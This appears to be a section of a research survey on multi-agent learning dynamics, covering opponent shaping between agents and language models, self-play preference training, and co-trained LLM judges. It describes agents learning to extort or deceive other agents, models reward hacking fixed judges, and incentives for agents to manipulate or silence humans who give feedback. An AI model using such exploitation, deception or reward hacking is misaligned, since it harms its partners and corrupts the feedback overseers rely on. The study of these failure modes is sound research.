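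Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the exact version of this theorem is narrow, because it depends on a game with unusual coincidences in its payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence. Under a weaker definition, the rule "head straight for a chosen equilibrium" works in every game, but following it requires computing the equilibrium first, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for all games. After seven decades of research, no known rule both needs little computation at each step and reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty.

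These results concern the worst case. Milionis and colleagues note that some rules with random choices do converge to approximate equilibria. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games with many players and relatively few actions each. A simple rule reaches an equilibrium without randomized choices in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. It is unclear how closely real training tasks resemble typical games of this kind, since developers choose their tasks and rewards for a purpose.

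### Today's partners and tomorrow's

The 0.3-weighted reward shows how a reward can pass its tests and later fail. Suppose a developer tests it on A while B always defects. Cooperating earns A 1.5 and defecting earns 1, so training makes A cooperate. If B then learns to cooperate 90% of the time, cooperating earns A 2.85 and defecting earns 3.25, so the same reward now trains A to defect.

In the xy game, the direction that helps each player reverses every half-lap, or about every 32 steps, so a test at one moment can show the opposite of a test a little later. A developer would learn more by testing the reward against a range of partners, including some that have kept training against the agent.

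Su and colleagues propose having a language model revise the rewards as the agents change. They acknowledge that frequent revisions may destabilize learning, because the rewards then change along with the agents.

### Uneven updates in teams of language models

Teams of language models can become unstable for a more mundane reason. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the group's mean and standard deviation. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, point out that some agents act more often than others, and in different attempts, so the group's statistics can fit an individual agent badly. Compared with using the agent's own statistics, this multiplies the average squared size of its updates by roughly

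(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) ÷ σ²

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ are the same figures for the steps on which agent k acted.

Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed, so μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.3. A search agent acts once in each of two attempts, one of which fails, so μₖ and σₖ are both 0.5. Its step in the successful attempt scores +0.33 and its step in the failed one scores −3, and the formula gives a factor of 4.6. *Dr. MAS* instead uses each agent's own mean and standard deviation, so the two steps score +1 and −1 and the factor is 1.

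Feng and colleagues tested this on a search team with three roles. A verifier decided whether the team needed more evidence, a search agent looked for it, and an answer agent wrote the reply. The team made five attempts at each training question. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks, for agents that shared one set of weights and for agents with separate weights.

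| | Group statistics | Each agent's own statistics |
|---|---|---|
| **3-billion-parameter model, shared weights** | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| **3-billion-parameter model, separate weights** | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| **7-billion-parameter model, shared weights** | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| **7-billion-parameter model, separate weights** | 28.0% | 43.8% |

The team that scored 28.0% had learned never to call its search agent, which Feng and colleagues attribute to oversized updates. Using only each agent's own mean raised the team's score to 39.1%, and using only each agent's own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%. On maths problems, where a solver worked with a verifier, the new method gained 2.2 to 4.5 points.

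The 15.2% improvement on search reported in the abstract is relative. The average gain is 5.3 percentage points, and three-quarters of it comes from the one team that collapsed. The method evens out the size of updates, but that doesn't necessarily make the agents settle. In the xy game, both players make updates of well-behaved size with exact gradients and still spiral outwards. Feng and colleagues say the method leaves other sources of instability unsolved, including credit assignment across agents and turns.

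### Self-play on preferences

Developers can also treat preference training as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a preference function gives the probability that one answer beats the other. One side's chance of winning is 1 minus the other's, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. The preference function can represent circular preferences, where answer A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, which no scoring of single answers can reproduce. Even then, the game has an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. Because both sides have the same choices, a developer can look for this policy by training a model against its own current version.

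*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, for three rounds on two small open models. In each round the model wrote five answers to each prompt. GPT-4o, which had also written an answer, scored all six from 0 to 6. Training then favoured the higher-scoring answer in pairs whose scores differed enough, usually by at least 2 points. Later rounds also reused some earlier pairs.

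The table shows how often each model's answers beat GPT-4o's on 805 test prompts, adjusted for length and with GPT-4o as the judge. It also gives the average answer length in characters.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, win rate** | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, length** | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| **Mistral 7B, win rate** | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
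| **Mistral 7B, length** | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |

Both models improved, but neither had clearly settled. Llama's win rate rose more in round 3 than in round 2, and Mistral's answers were still getting longer, by 40%. When a larger Mistral model did the scoring, the smaller one's win rate fell from 16.4% to 14.3%, then rose to 16.3%. Each version was run only once, so it's impossible to tell whether this is a cycle or noise.

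The reused pairs may have helped to prevent cycling. In a version where the model first learned to imitate highly rated answers, leaving out the old pairs reduced Llama's final win rate from 44.9% to 35.0%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the model may have returned to behaviour that earlier rounds had trained out, though they observed only the scores.

GPT-4o supplied answers, scored the training data, judged the test and was the opponent, so part of the gain may come from resembling GPT-4o. GPT-4o also stayed fixed throughout. If the judge were learning too, the game would change from round to round, a problem discussed below under AI judges.

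### What the proofs assume about the learner

The convergence proof for Direct Nash Optimization applies to a random mixture of the model versions from every round. Tsai and colleagues tested only individual versions, as most developers would. Using the mixture would mean keeping every version and picking one at random. Averaging the networks' weights is no substitute. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) points out that the usual argument for averaging does not hold outside convex-like problems, and training neural networks is not a convex-like problem.

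The method's guarantee for a single round assumes that the model can represent the ideal updated policy and that the training data cover the answers that matter. Tsai and colleagues note that using a neural network doesn't ensure either condition. The proof for potential games by Leonardos and colleagues assumes that each action in each state has its own adjustable probability, but in a language model, an update for one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts. Gidel and colleagues note that when the players are neural networks, an equilibrium without randomization may not exist.

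*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most analyses also assume the preference game is fixed and known, whereas a developer learns preferences only through costly comparisons. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), when two policies compete, the last version of each provably converges under some algorithms, but self-play with more than two policies has no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium.

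### Settling on a bad outcome

A proof of convergence wouldn't show that the agents converge to a good outcome. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, is a potential game. If Φ is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when one agent defects and 3 for mutual defection, then whenever one agent alone switches its action, its payoff changes by the same amount as Φ. Φ is highest at mutual defection, where each agent gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

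That outcome is stable in every sense. The policies and their average both converge to it. Defecting remains the best response after any disturbance, and a new agent that plays the same game with each of the others gives them no reason to cooperate. Better update rules would only bring the agents there more reliably. The search team likewise learned a consistent policy that nobody wanted, which was to stop searching.

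Failing to settle is not always bad. De Montbrun and Renault identify a class of non-zero-sum games in which optimistic learners either reach a Nash equilibrium or both players' payoffs grow without limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that never settled and spent equal time in all four cells would average 2.25 each, more than twice what they get once they settle.

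## Influencing how another agent learns

When several agents learn together, each one changes what the others learn, usually as a side effect. An agent can also do this deliberately, by choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns. This is called *opponent shaping*, even when both agents could gain.

### Shaping, predicting and paying

An agent that *predicts* another estimates the other's policy after its next update and prepares the best response, taking the update as given. An agent that *shapes* another takes into account that its own behaviour can change that update. An agent that *rewards* another adds to the other's reward directly, as in *PIMbot* (2023), where robots send each other incentive rewards. Shaping changes only the experience the other agent learns from and leaves its reward rule unchanged.

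Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section repeatedly, and B cooperates at random half the time. A could do the same, or it could copy B's previous move. All four outcomes are equally likely either way, so A averages 2.25 with both policies, and a learner that treats B as fixed has no reason to prefer one. But A's choice affects what B learns. If B starts cooperating 60% of the time, B's average falls from 2.25 to 2.10 if A plays randomly, but rises to 2.44 if A copies. A shaping agent would therefore copy. Cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move is called *tit-for-tat*.

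### The LOLA rule

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into an update rule, known as LOLA. Let a and b be the adjustable weights of the two agents' policies, and V_A(a, b) and V_B(a, b) their expected returns. LOLA assumes that B is a *naive learner*, which raises its own return and treats A as fixed. B's next step is then

Δb = η ∇_b V_B(a, b)

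where ∇_b V_B is the direction in which B's weights must move to raise B's return, and η is the step size. Instead of its return today, A considers its return after B has taken this step:

V_A(a, b + Δb)

For a small step, this is approximately

V_A(a, b) + Δb · ∇_b V_A(a, b)

The added term is the gain or loss that B's step brings A. A now asks how changing its own weights would change this whole expression. Since B learns from how A plays, Δb depends on a, and A's weights should move in the direction

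∇_a V_A + η (∇_b V_A)ᵀ ∇_a∇_b V_B

The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇_b V_A measures which changes in B would help A, and ∇_a∇_b V_B measures how a change in A's policy would redirect B's next step. Multiplied together, they push A towards policies that teach B something useful to A. (A full derivative would have one more term, because ∇_b V_A also depends on a. Foerster and colleagues drop it to concentrate on the direction of B's learning.)

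In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the second term is −η(4 − p), where p is the probability that A cooperates, and it pushes A further towards defection. Defecting earns B 1 + p more than cooperating, so A's cooperation only strengthens B's reason to defect. In the repeated game, however, A can make its cooperation depend on what B did last time. If A becomes more likely to cooperate after B cooperates, and less likely after B defects, B's next learning step moves towards cooperation. The second term then favours reciprocity.

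In the original experiments' version of the game, each agent got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got −3. With exact gradients, two naive learners averaged −1.98 and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for the naive learners. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective, recounts that the tit-for-tat play surprised the researchers, who had not programmed it.

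When a LOLA agent was paired with a naive learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired with each other, though the LOLA agent gained more. An agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA, and tried to shape the partner's learning accordingly, gained nothing. These results raised hopes that self-interested agents would adopt shaping and that cooperation would follow.

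LOLA needs the other agent's weights, rewards and learning rule, and it looks only one learning step ahead. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the other agent's policy from its moves. In a grid game where taking the other player's coins hurts that player, about 60% of the coins these agents took were their own colour, down from 80% with full access.

### The other agent's learning as an environment

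*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the formula with a larger reinforcement learning problem. Its method, M-FOS, plays a "meta-game" in which each step is a whole episode of the original game. The state consists of both agents' current policies, the action is the policy M-FOS will use in the next episode, and the reward is its total reward in that episode. After each episode, the other agent updates its policy with its own learning method, which M-FOS doesn't need to know. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximizes M-FOS's total reward over 100 such updates, so M-FOS can give up reward early to lead the other agent to learn a policy that gives M-FOS more reward later.

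M-FOS exploited naive learners by influencing how they learned. In the same version of the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −0.51 and the naive learner averaged −2.14. M-FOS did better than it would have under mutual cooperation, while the naive learner did worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent was cooperating, then alternated between defection and a policy close to extortion. The naive learner needed several updates to catch up with each switch.

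*Extortion* here means a kind of fixed strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson found in 2012. It ties the two players' payoffs together so that whatever the other player gains by cooperating, the extortioner gains more, but the other player still does best by cooperating fully. M-FOS came close to such a strategy against an opponent that always saw M-FOS's next policy and played the best response to it.

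M-FOS also appeared to exploit LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09 with the better of two training methods. With the other method, the scores were −1.03 and −1.02, which is almost full cooperation, so exploiting LOLA depended on how well M-FOS searched for a weakness.

### Shaping between language models

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for language models. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the meta-game approach instead. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to each. A player moved by writing a single token, such as "C" or "D", and received a penalty for writing anything else.

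Training ran in trials of five 20-round episodes. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to maximize its reward over all five. The ordinary learner's prompt contained the rules and the last round's moves. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of every outcome in the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The shaper never saw its opponent's weights, so it could learn about the opponent's updates only from how these counts changed.

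The games were the following:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the first section, except that a lone defector got 4 instead of 5.
- In matching pennies, one player won 1 from the other if their coins matched and lost 1 if they didn't.
- In chicken, a player that drove straight while the other swerved got 3 and the other 1. Both got 2 if both swerved and −5 if they crashed.
- In the stag hunt, hunting a stag together paid 4 each and hunting hares 1 each. A player that hunted a hare while the other went for the stag got 3 and the other 0.
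- A cooperative prisoner's dilemma raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and changed nothing else.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average reward per round.

| | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
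| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Cooperative prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally cut it again. By the end, the shaper defected and the opponent cooperated in nearly every round. The opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. One likely reason it didn't learn this is that a model rarely tries defecting when it nearly always cooperates, so it gets little evidence that defecting earns more.

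The same method produced cooperation in the last two games. In the stag hunt, 90% of the ordinary pairs had settled on hunting hares, and the shaper got every pair to hunt the stag. But in both games mutual cooperation was the shaper's best outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's reward between the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and that change determined whether the opponent scored 0.10 or 2.86.

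The shaper's extra information doesn't explain the results. When an ordinary learner received a count of outcomes in the current episode, both players still ended the prisoner's dilemma with 1.00. In chicken, the better-informed learner's apparent gain, 2.60 against 1.38, came from the opponent's initial habits. With different labels for the opponent's moves, the informed learner got 1.00 and the opponent 3.00. Shaping also worked against the relabelled opponent and against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

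The experiment used one small model, five training runs per shaping result, and games with two moves in which the players could not talk. Garcia Segura and colleagues also adjusted the shaper's learning settings for each game, which a real adversary might not be able to do easily.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, aimed for cooperation from the start and let the agents exchange messages in one of their games. They used Advantage Alignment, a shaping rule that needs less computation. It reinforces actions that help the other agent when recent rounds have gone well for the agent being trained, and actions that hurt the other agent when they have gone badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 2.96 per round with the shaping term and 1.00 without it.

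In the game with messages, two players each have a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the hands determine how much each player values some coins. The players tell each other about their hands, then propose how to split the coins. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat that model, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock. A new agent trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents instead learned that cooperating earned it the most reward. So an agent can shape what another agent learns even when its own weights no longer change.

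The averages make the method look more reliable than it was. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. The trained agents also took advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally. In the coin game, they earned 44.9 while those partners earned 37.1.

### When both agents shape

When two LOLA agents learn together, each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in return. The agents still learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a version of chicken where a crash gives each player −100, they averaged −85.96 because each kept driving straight to make the other swerve.

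*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains when shaping leads to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A shaper that trains with naive learners learns to extort them. When two such shapers then train together, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. But shapers that train only with one another from the start remain in mutual defection, because they never see a partner learn and so get no evidence that their actions affect what it learns. Groups that mix shapers and naive learners also learn to cooperate, because the naive learners make it rewarding for shapers to leave mutual defection and the other shapers make extortion unrewarding.

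The same account explains LOLA's success. If a LOLA agent simulates its partner taking only a few learning steps, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is also shaping its partner's learning, and the two agents cooperate. If it simulates many steps, the simulated partner behaves more like a naive learner, and both agents learn extortion. They do badly against each other, though either one's policy can extort a new naive learner.

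Meulemans and colleagues also derived a training rule, COALA-PG, that needs no access to the other agent's weights. A naive learner updates on a batch of many games, so one action in one game barely affects what it learns. COALA-PG adds up these small effects across the batch, while earlier methods gave them too little weight. In a game where two players must clean a river so that apples grow, shapers trained with COALA-PG got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. Although exploited, these partners earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods.

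The newest shaping method cooperates with a copy of itself but exploits a naive learner. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the method, DUOS, in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They trained a network to serve as an agent's learning rule, using only that agent's own experience and payoffs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the first section, two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. When DUOS played a naive learner, by the end DUOS cooperated in 16.4% of rounds and the naive learner in 92.9%. Those rates give DUOS about 4.4 per round and the naive learner about 0.6, less than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. Their combined payoff is about 5, compared with 2 under mutual defection, so looking only at the total would again miss the exploitation.

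In chicken, DUOS mostly crashed when it played against M-FOS and another shaper, because neither side yielded. Shaping is therefore most likely to bring cooperation when both agents can shape, they have trained with suitable partners, and the penalty for refusing to yield is mild. When an ordinary learner meets a shaper, the learner's outcome depends on what the shaper is rewarded for.

### Partners that adapt within an episode

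An agent can be shaped without changing its weights. Language models, for example, adapt to earlier text in a conversation, which is called in-context learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small sequence models that played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. The agents weren't told whom they were facing, so they learned to infer it from their opponent's moves and adjust during the game.

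That flexibility made them exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a second against it, and the second learned to extort it within a single game. When they trained two extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative, as in the earlier work. Agents trained on the full mixture also learned to cooperate. When the researchers revealed each opponent's identity or removed the fixed strategies, the agents defected against each other.

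The players made simple moves and did not converse, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to language models in real conversations. It still suggests that a developer can't rule out shaping just by freezing an agent's weights before release. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) likewise target what other agents believe, without changing their weights.

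### Whether the developer could notice

Shaping can look like normal learning in the exploited agent's training, because every update follows the agent's own reward and nobody has tampered with its code or data. One warning sign is a reward below what the agent could guarantee itself. M-FOS, the language-model shaper and DUOS all left their opponents below that level in the prisoner's dilemma. But an extorted agent can still end above it, and in most real tasks nobody knows what that level is.

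Lee and colleagues ran a more direct test by restarting the naive learner's training against a frozen copy of DUOS's final policy. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Training against the final policy alone would have led it to defect, so its earlier cooperation must have come from the way DUOS changed over time. A developer that controls both agents could run the same test, but if the partner belongs to another company, the developer would need a copy of it. The test also misses shapers that don't change, such as a fixed extortion strategy, which has the same effect frozen or not.

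More capable models may not be much better protected against an opponent that models how another agent learns. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models against such an opponent in a hiding-and-seeking game. The language models' payoffs did not rise steadily with model size or with the amount of reasoning requested.

### Manipulating the people who give feedback

An agent can also influence another agent's learning through the people who train it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes feedback tampering in the single-agent case, where an agent manipulates a human into rating it more highly. Ward (2022) points out in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* that an agent may also have an incentive to manipulate the human who trains a different agent.

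The argument uses a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and which marks each agent's decisions and rewards. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) uses such diagrams to work out which variables an agent has reason to control and which it has reason to respond to. In Ward's example, Ann and Ben each have an AI agent that makes vaccines. There are two types, and Ann and Ben want them in different proportions. Neither agent knows its principal's preference at first, so each learns it from what its principal says. The diagram then contains this path:

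Ann's agent's action → Ben's feedback → what Ben's agent learns to want → the vaccines Ben's agent makes → Ann's agent's reward

Ann's agent may gain by interfering with Ben's feedback, because the path ends at the agent's own reward. In the example, it can poison Ben so that he gives no feedback. Ward calls this a *manipulation incentive*, meaning that the agent's best policy changes another player's action and leaves that player worse off. The definition includes harm that is only a side effect of the best policy, so the agent doesn't have to plan to deceive or harm anyone.

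As a remedy, Ward proposed having each agent assume that people's preferences are similar, so that Ann's agent can learn about Ann from Ben's feedback. If silencing Ben is worth 2 to the agent and his answer would be worth 3 as information, the agent does better to let him speak. But the researcher Rohin Shah objected that this protection is temporary, because once the agent has learned what Ann wants, Ben's answer is worth nothing to it and silencing him is still worth 2. Ward agreed that this was a problem and that the assumption may be false. An agent that values Ben's answers might even interrogate him to extract more of them.

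Once manipulation is possible, the other agent also has difficulty correcting for it. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on what the person wants, the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their wishes. Ben's agent faces the same difficulty if it merely can't tell whether anyone has manipulated him, and watching him for longer would not help.

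Ward gives an argument but no observed case. The shaping experiments above don't supply one either, since their agents influenced each other through moves and messages and no human gave feedback. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that an incentive doesn't imply that a trained agent will act on it. The nearest experimental parallel here is in *PIMbot*, where an adversarial robot sends the others a constant false incentive, large enough to outweigh the rest of their reward. This corrupts the reward the other robots learn from, but the researchers designed the attack themselves, and it bypasses human judgement.

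## When one model's judgement is another's reward

Human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers often use one model's assessment of another's answers as reward, as DeepSeek did for open-ended requests. A model in this role is called a *judge*. It may give a single score, compare two answers, or apply a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points for each.

A *fixed* judge stays the same throughout training. With a *periodically retrained* judge, the developer pauses every so often to update the judge on the model's latest answers. A *co-trained* judge learns continually alongside the model. Periodic retraining and co-training differ in degree, since a developer can retrain the judge as often as every training step.

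None of these arrangements is safe by default. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to judges reducing many qualities to one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. A fixed judge keeps its blind spots, and a model trained against it for long enough tends to find them. A judge that adapts could correct them, but the paper warns that the two models often come to share blind spots instead.

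### How fixed judges fail

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against small fixed judges and rescored their answers with a stronger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The scores given by the small judges rose almost to the maximum. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the stronger judge's scores showed severe reward hacking. When the small judges reasoned first, the stronger judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The sudden rise suggests the models had found an effective strategy for getting high scores. But the stronger judge is also a language model, so its scores don't show whether the models were writing better answers or just answers that language models rate highly.

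A judge's accuracy on a standard test is a poor guide to how well it will train a model. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against Skywork-RM-V2, a fixed reward model that scores 86.4% on RewardBench 2, a test of picking the better answer. The trained model averaged 59.7% on twelve benchmarks. Training the same model with rubrics written by an untrained copy of itself gave an average of 67.5%, although those rubrics scored only 26.2% on RewardBench 2. This fits the idea that the model trained against Skywork-RM-V2 exploited that reward model's weaknesses.

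A fixed judge can also stop being informative once most answers score near the maximum. The answers then tie, and the group scoring described in the first section gives every attempt zero. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that saturated high scores were the main cause of this problem in EvoLM, which alternates between training the model and training its rubric writer. Using the rewards to decide when to switch worked better than switching on a fixed schedule or at random. Within EvoLM, switching every 50 steps averaged 69.3%, compared with 67.9% for every 2 steps and 68.7% for every 100, so updating the judge as often as possible isn't clearly best.

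### A game between a model and its judge

Suppose a model can do real work or take a shortcut, such as using a confident tone in place of a careful calculation. The judge can score substance or surface. Both get 3 if the model does real work and the judge scores substance, or if the model takes the shortcut and the judge scores surface. Otherwise both get 0. Real work also reduces the model's payoff by 1. The table shows the model's payoff after this deduction, then the judge's.

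| | Judge scores substance | Judge scores surface |
|---|---|---|
| **Model does real work** | 2, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **Model takes the shortcut** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matches are Nash equilibria. The model prefers the shortcut, which gives it 3 instead of 2, and the judge gets 3 either way.

If the judge scores substance with probability s, the model's expected reward is 3s − 1 for real work and 3 − 3s for the shortcut, so real work is better only when s is above two-thirds. Scoring substance is better for the judge only when the model does real work more than half the time. If both probabilities start at one-half, the expected reward is 0.5 for real work and 1.5 for the shortcut. Training therefore pushes the model towards the shortcut, and then pushes the judge away from scoring substance.

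When a fixed judge scores substance 60% of the time, the shortcut also earns the model more than real work does, 1.2 against 0.8. At 70%, real work earns 1.1 and the shortcut 0.9, so a fixed judge is good enough here if it scores substance often enough. Letting that judge adapt could make things worse. If the model currently does real work 40% of the time, the judge earns 1.8 for scoring surface and 1.2 for scoring substance, so training makes it score substance less than 70% of the time.

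An *external anchor* is a source of correction that the models in a training loop cannot change, such as known answers or human labels. Suppose the developer checks each of the judge's scores against known answers with probability q, and subtracts L from the judge's reward whenever a check shows that it rewarded a shortcut. In the bad equilibrium, the judge's expected reward is then 3 − qL for scoring surface and 0 for switching to substance. Once qL exceeds 3, scoring substance is better for the judge whatever the model does. The model's best response is then real work, so only the good equilibrium remains. With a penalty of 10, the developer must check more than 30% of the judge's scores, and with a penalty of 100, more than 3%.

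Weaker checks still help. At qL = 2, the bad equilibrium remains, but the judge does better by scoring substance once the model does real work a quarter of the time, rather than half.

The developer could instead use the known answers to reward the model directly, replacing the judge's score on a share q of tasks. If the judge scores surface on the rest, real work earns 3q − 1 and the shortcut earns 3 − 3q, so real work earns more only when q exceeds two-thirds. In this game, the developer needs far fewer known answers if it uses them to train the judge.

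### What an anchor demands in practice

A large penalty reduces the share of answers that need checking, but a common training method removes this benefit. In group scoring, a developer might sample 16 judgements of the same answer and compare their rewards. Dividing the differences by the group's standard deviation removes the effect of L's size, so a penalty of 100 has no more effect than a penalty of 10. At the bad equilibrium, judgements that reward the shortcut then gain as much on each unchecked answer as they lose on each checked one, so the checks must cover more than half of the answers, however large the penalty. Without the division, the condition is again that qL exceeds 3.

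The judge also mustn't be able to recognize the checked tasks. If they are all maths problems with short answers, a judge can learn to score substance on those and polish on everything else. Essays, for example, would never be checked, however high the overall rate of checks. This is a serious limitation, because developers need judges most where known answers are scarce. Human labels cover more kinds of task, but people can also mistake polish for substance, and the judge is then penalized for judging better than they did.

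*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a working compromise for training a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent. A rule-based verifier supplies part of the reward, and the judge's biases cannot affect that part. The developers also tried having a judge decide whether a predicted response could have come from a real environment. When the prediction was nearly identical to the real response, either verdict gave the model an unreliable training signal.

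### What earns the judge its reward

In the game, the judge earns reward for matching the model. Real systems reward their judges for different things, which affects how easily a shared shortcut could develop. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) co-trains a rubric writer with the model it evaluates, as does EvoLM (Li and colleagues). *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that scores each step of a search agent's work. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a critic writes advice that another model uses to revise its answer. *Multi-Agent Evolve* uses a single network to propose, solve and judge.

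| | What earns reward for the judge, critic or rubric writer | External anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **EvoLM** | A wider score gap between the model's newer and older answers | None |
| **EvoRubrics** | Separating good answers from bad, varied criteria, similarity to reference rubrics, and useful feedback | Reference rubrics |
| **ARCO** | Step scores that add up to the real outcome | Known answers |
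| **Kim and colleagues' critic** | Advice that a fixed judge finds valid, followed and effective | None |
| **Multi-Agent Evolve** | Giving a score in the right format | None |

EvoLM and the critic depend on judges that training cannot change. But these judges give opinions, which a model can learn to exploit, so the table doesn't list them as anchors.

### Rewarding a judge for telling answers apart

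In EvoLM, Qwen3-8B both answers questions and writes a rubric for each one, and a frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters applies the rubrics. A rubric earns more reward when it leads the judge to score a better answer further above a worse one. The model's current answer is assumed to be better than one it wrote 20 to 100 training steps earlier, so nobody labels which answer is better.

That assumption could produce a shared shortcut. If the model has started to pad its answers, padding distinguishes the new answers from the old, so a rubric that rewards padding receives the highest reward. Training on that rubric then reinforces the padding, and nothing outside the loop corrects it.

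There is no sign in the results that this happened on a large scale in 500 steps. The co-trained model averaged 69.3% on the twelve benchmarks, most of which have known answers. Training the rubric writer first and the model afterwards gave 68.3%, and using rubrics written by GPT-4.1 gave 66.7%. Co-training therefore beat training one after the other by only 1 point, less than the 1.4-point effect of changing how often training switches between the two roles.

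The rubrics also became more concrete. The share of criteria consisting only of a label fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share naming a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. One maths rubric put 80% of its weight on a criterion containing the expected answer, 144. Even a small judge can apply such a criterion reliably, but if the rubric writer gets the answer wrong, training rewards the wrong answer.

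EvoRubrics includes a test of what happens without an anchor. Its rubric writer is normally rewarded in equal parts for four things: spreading out the scores of different answers, writing criteria that differ from one another, resembling human-written reference rubrics for medical questions, and guiding revisions that raise an answer's score on those reference rubrics. In the version without the anchor, Ding and colleagues removed the reward for resemblance and used the new rubric itself to measure how much revisions improved the answers.

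The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. RaR-Medicine is also medical, while MT-Bench tests conversation and FollowBench tests instruction following. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and the others are percentages.

| | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
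| **After imitation training** | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.5 | 38.8 |
| **Fixed reference rubrics** | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| **Co-trained, with anchor** | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 53.9 |
| **Co-trained, without anchor** | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 34.5 |

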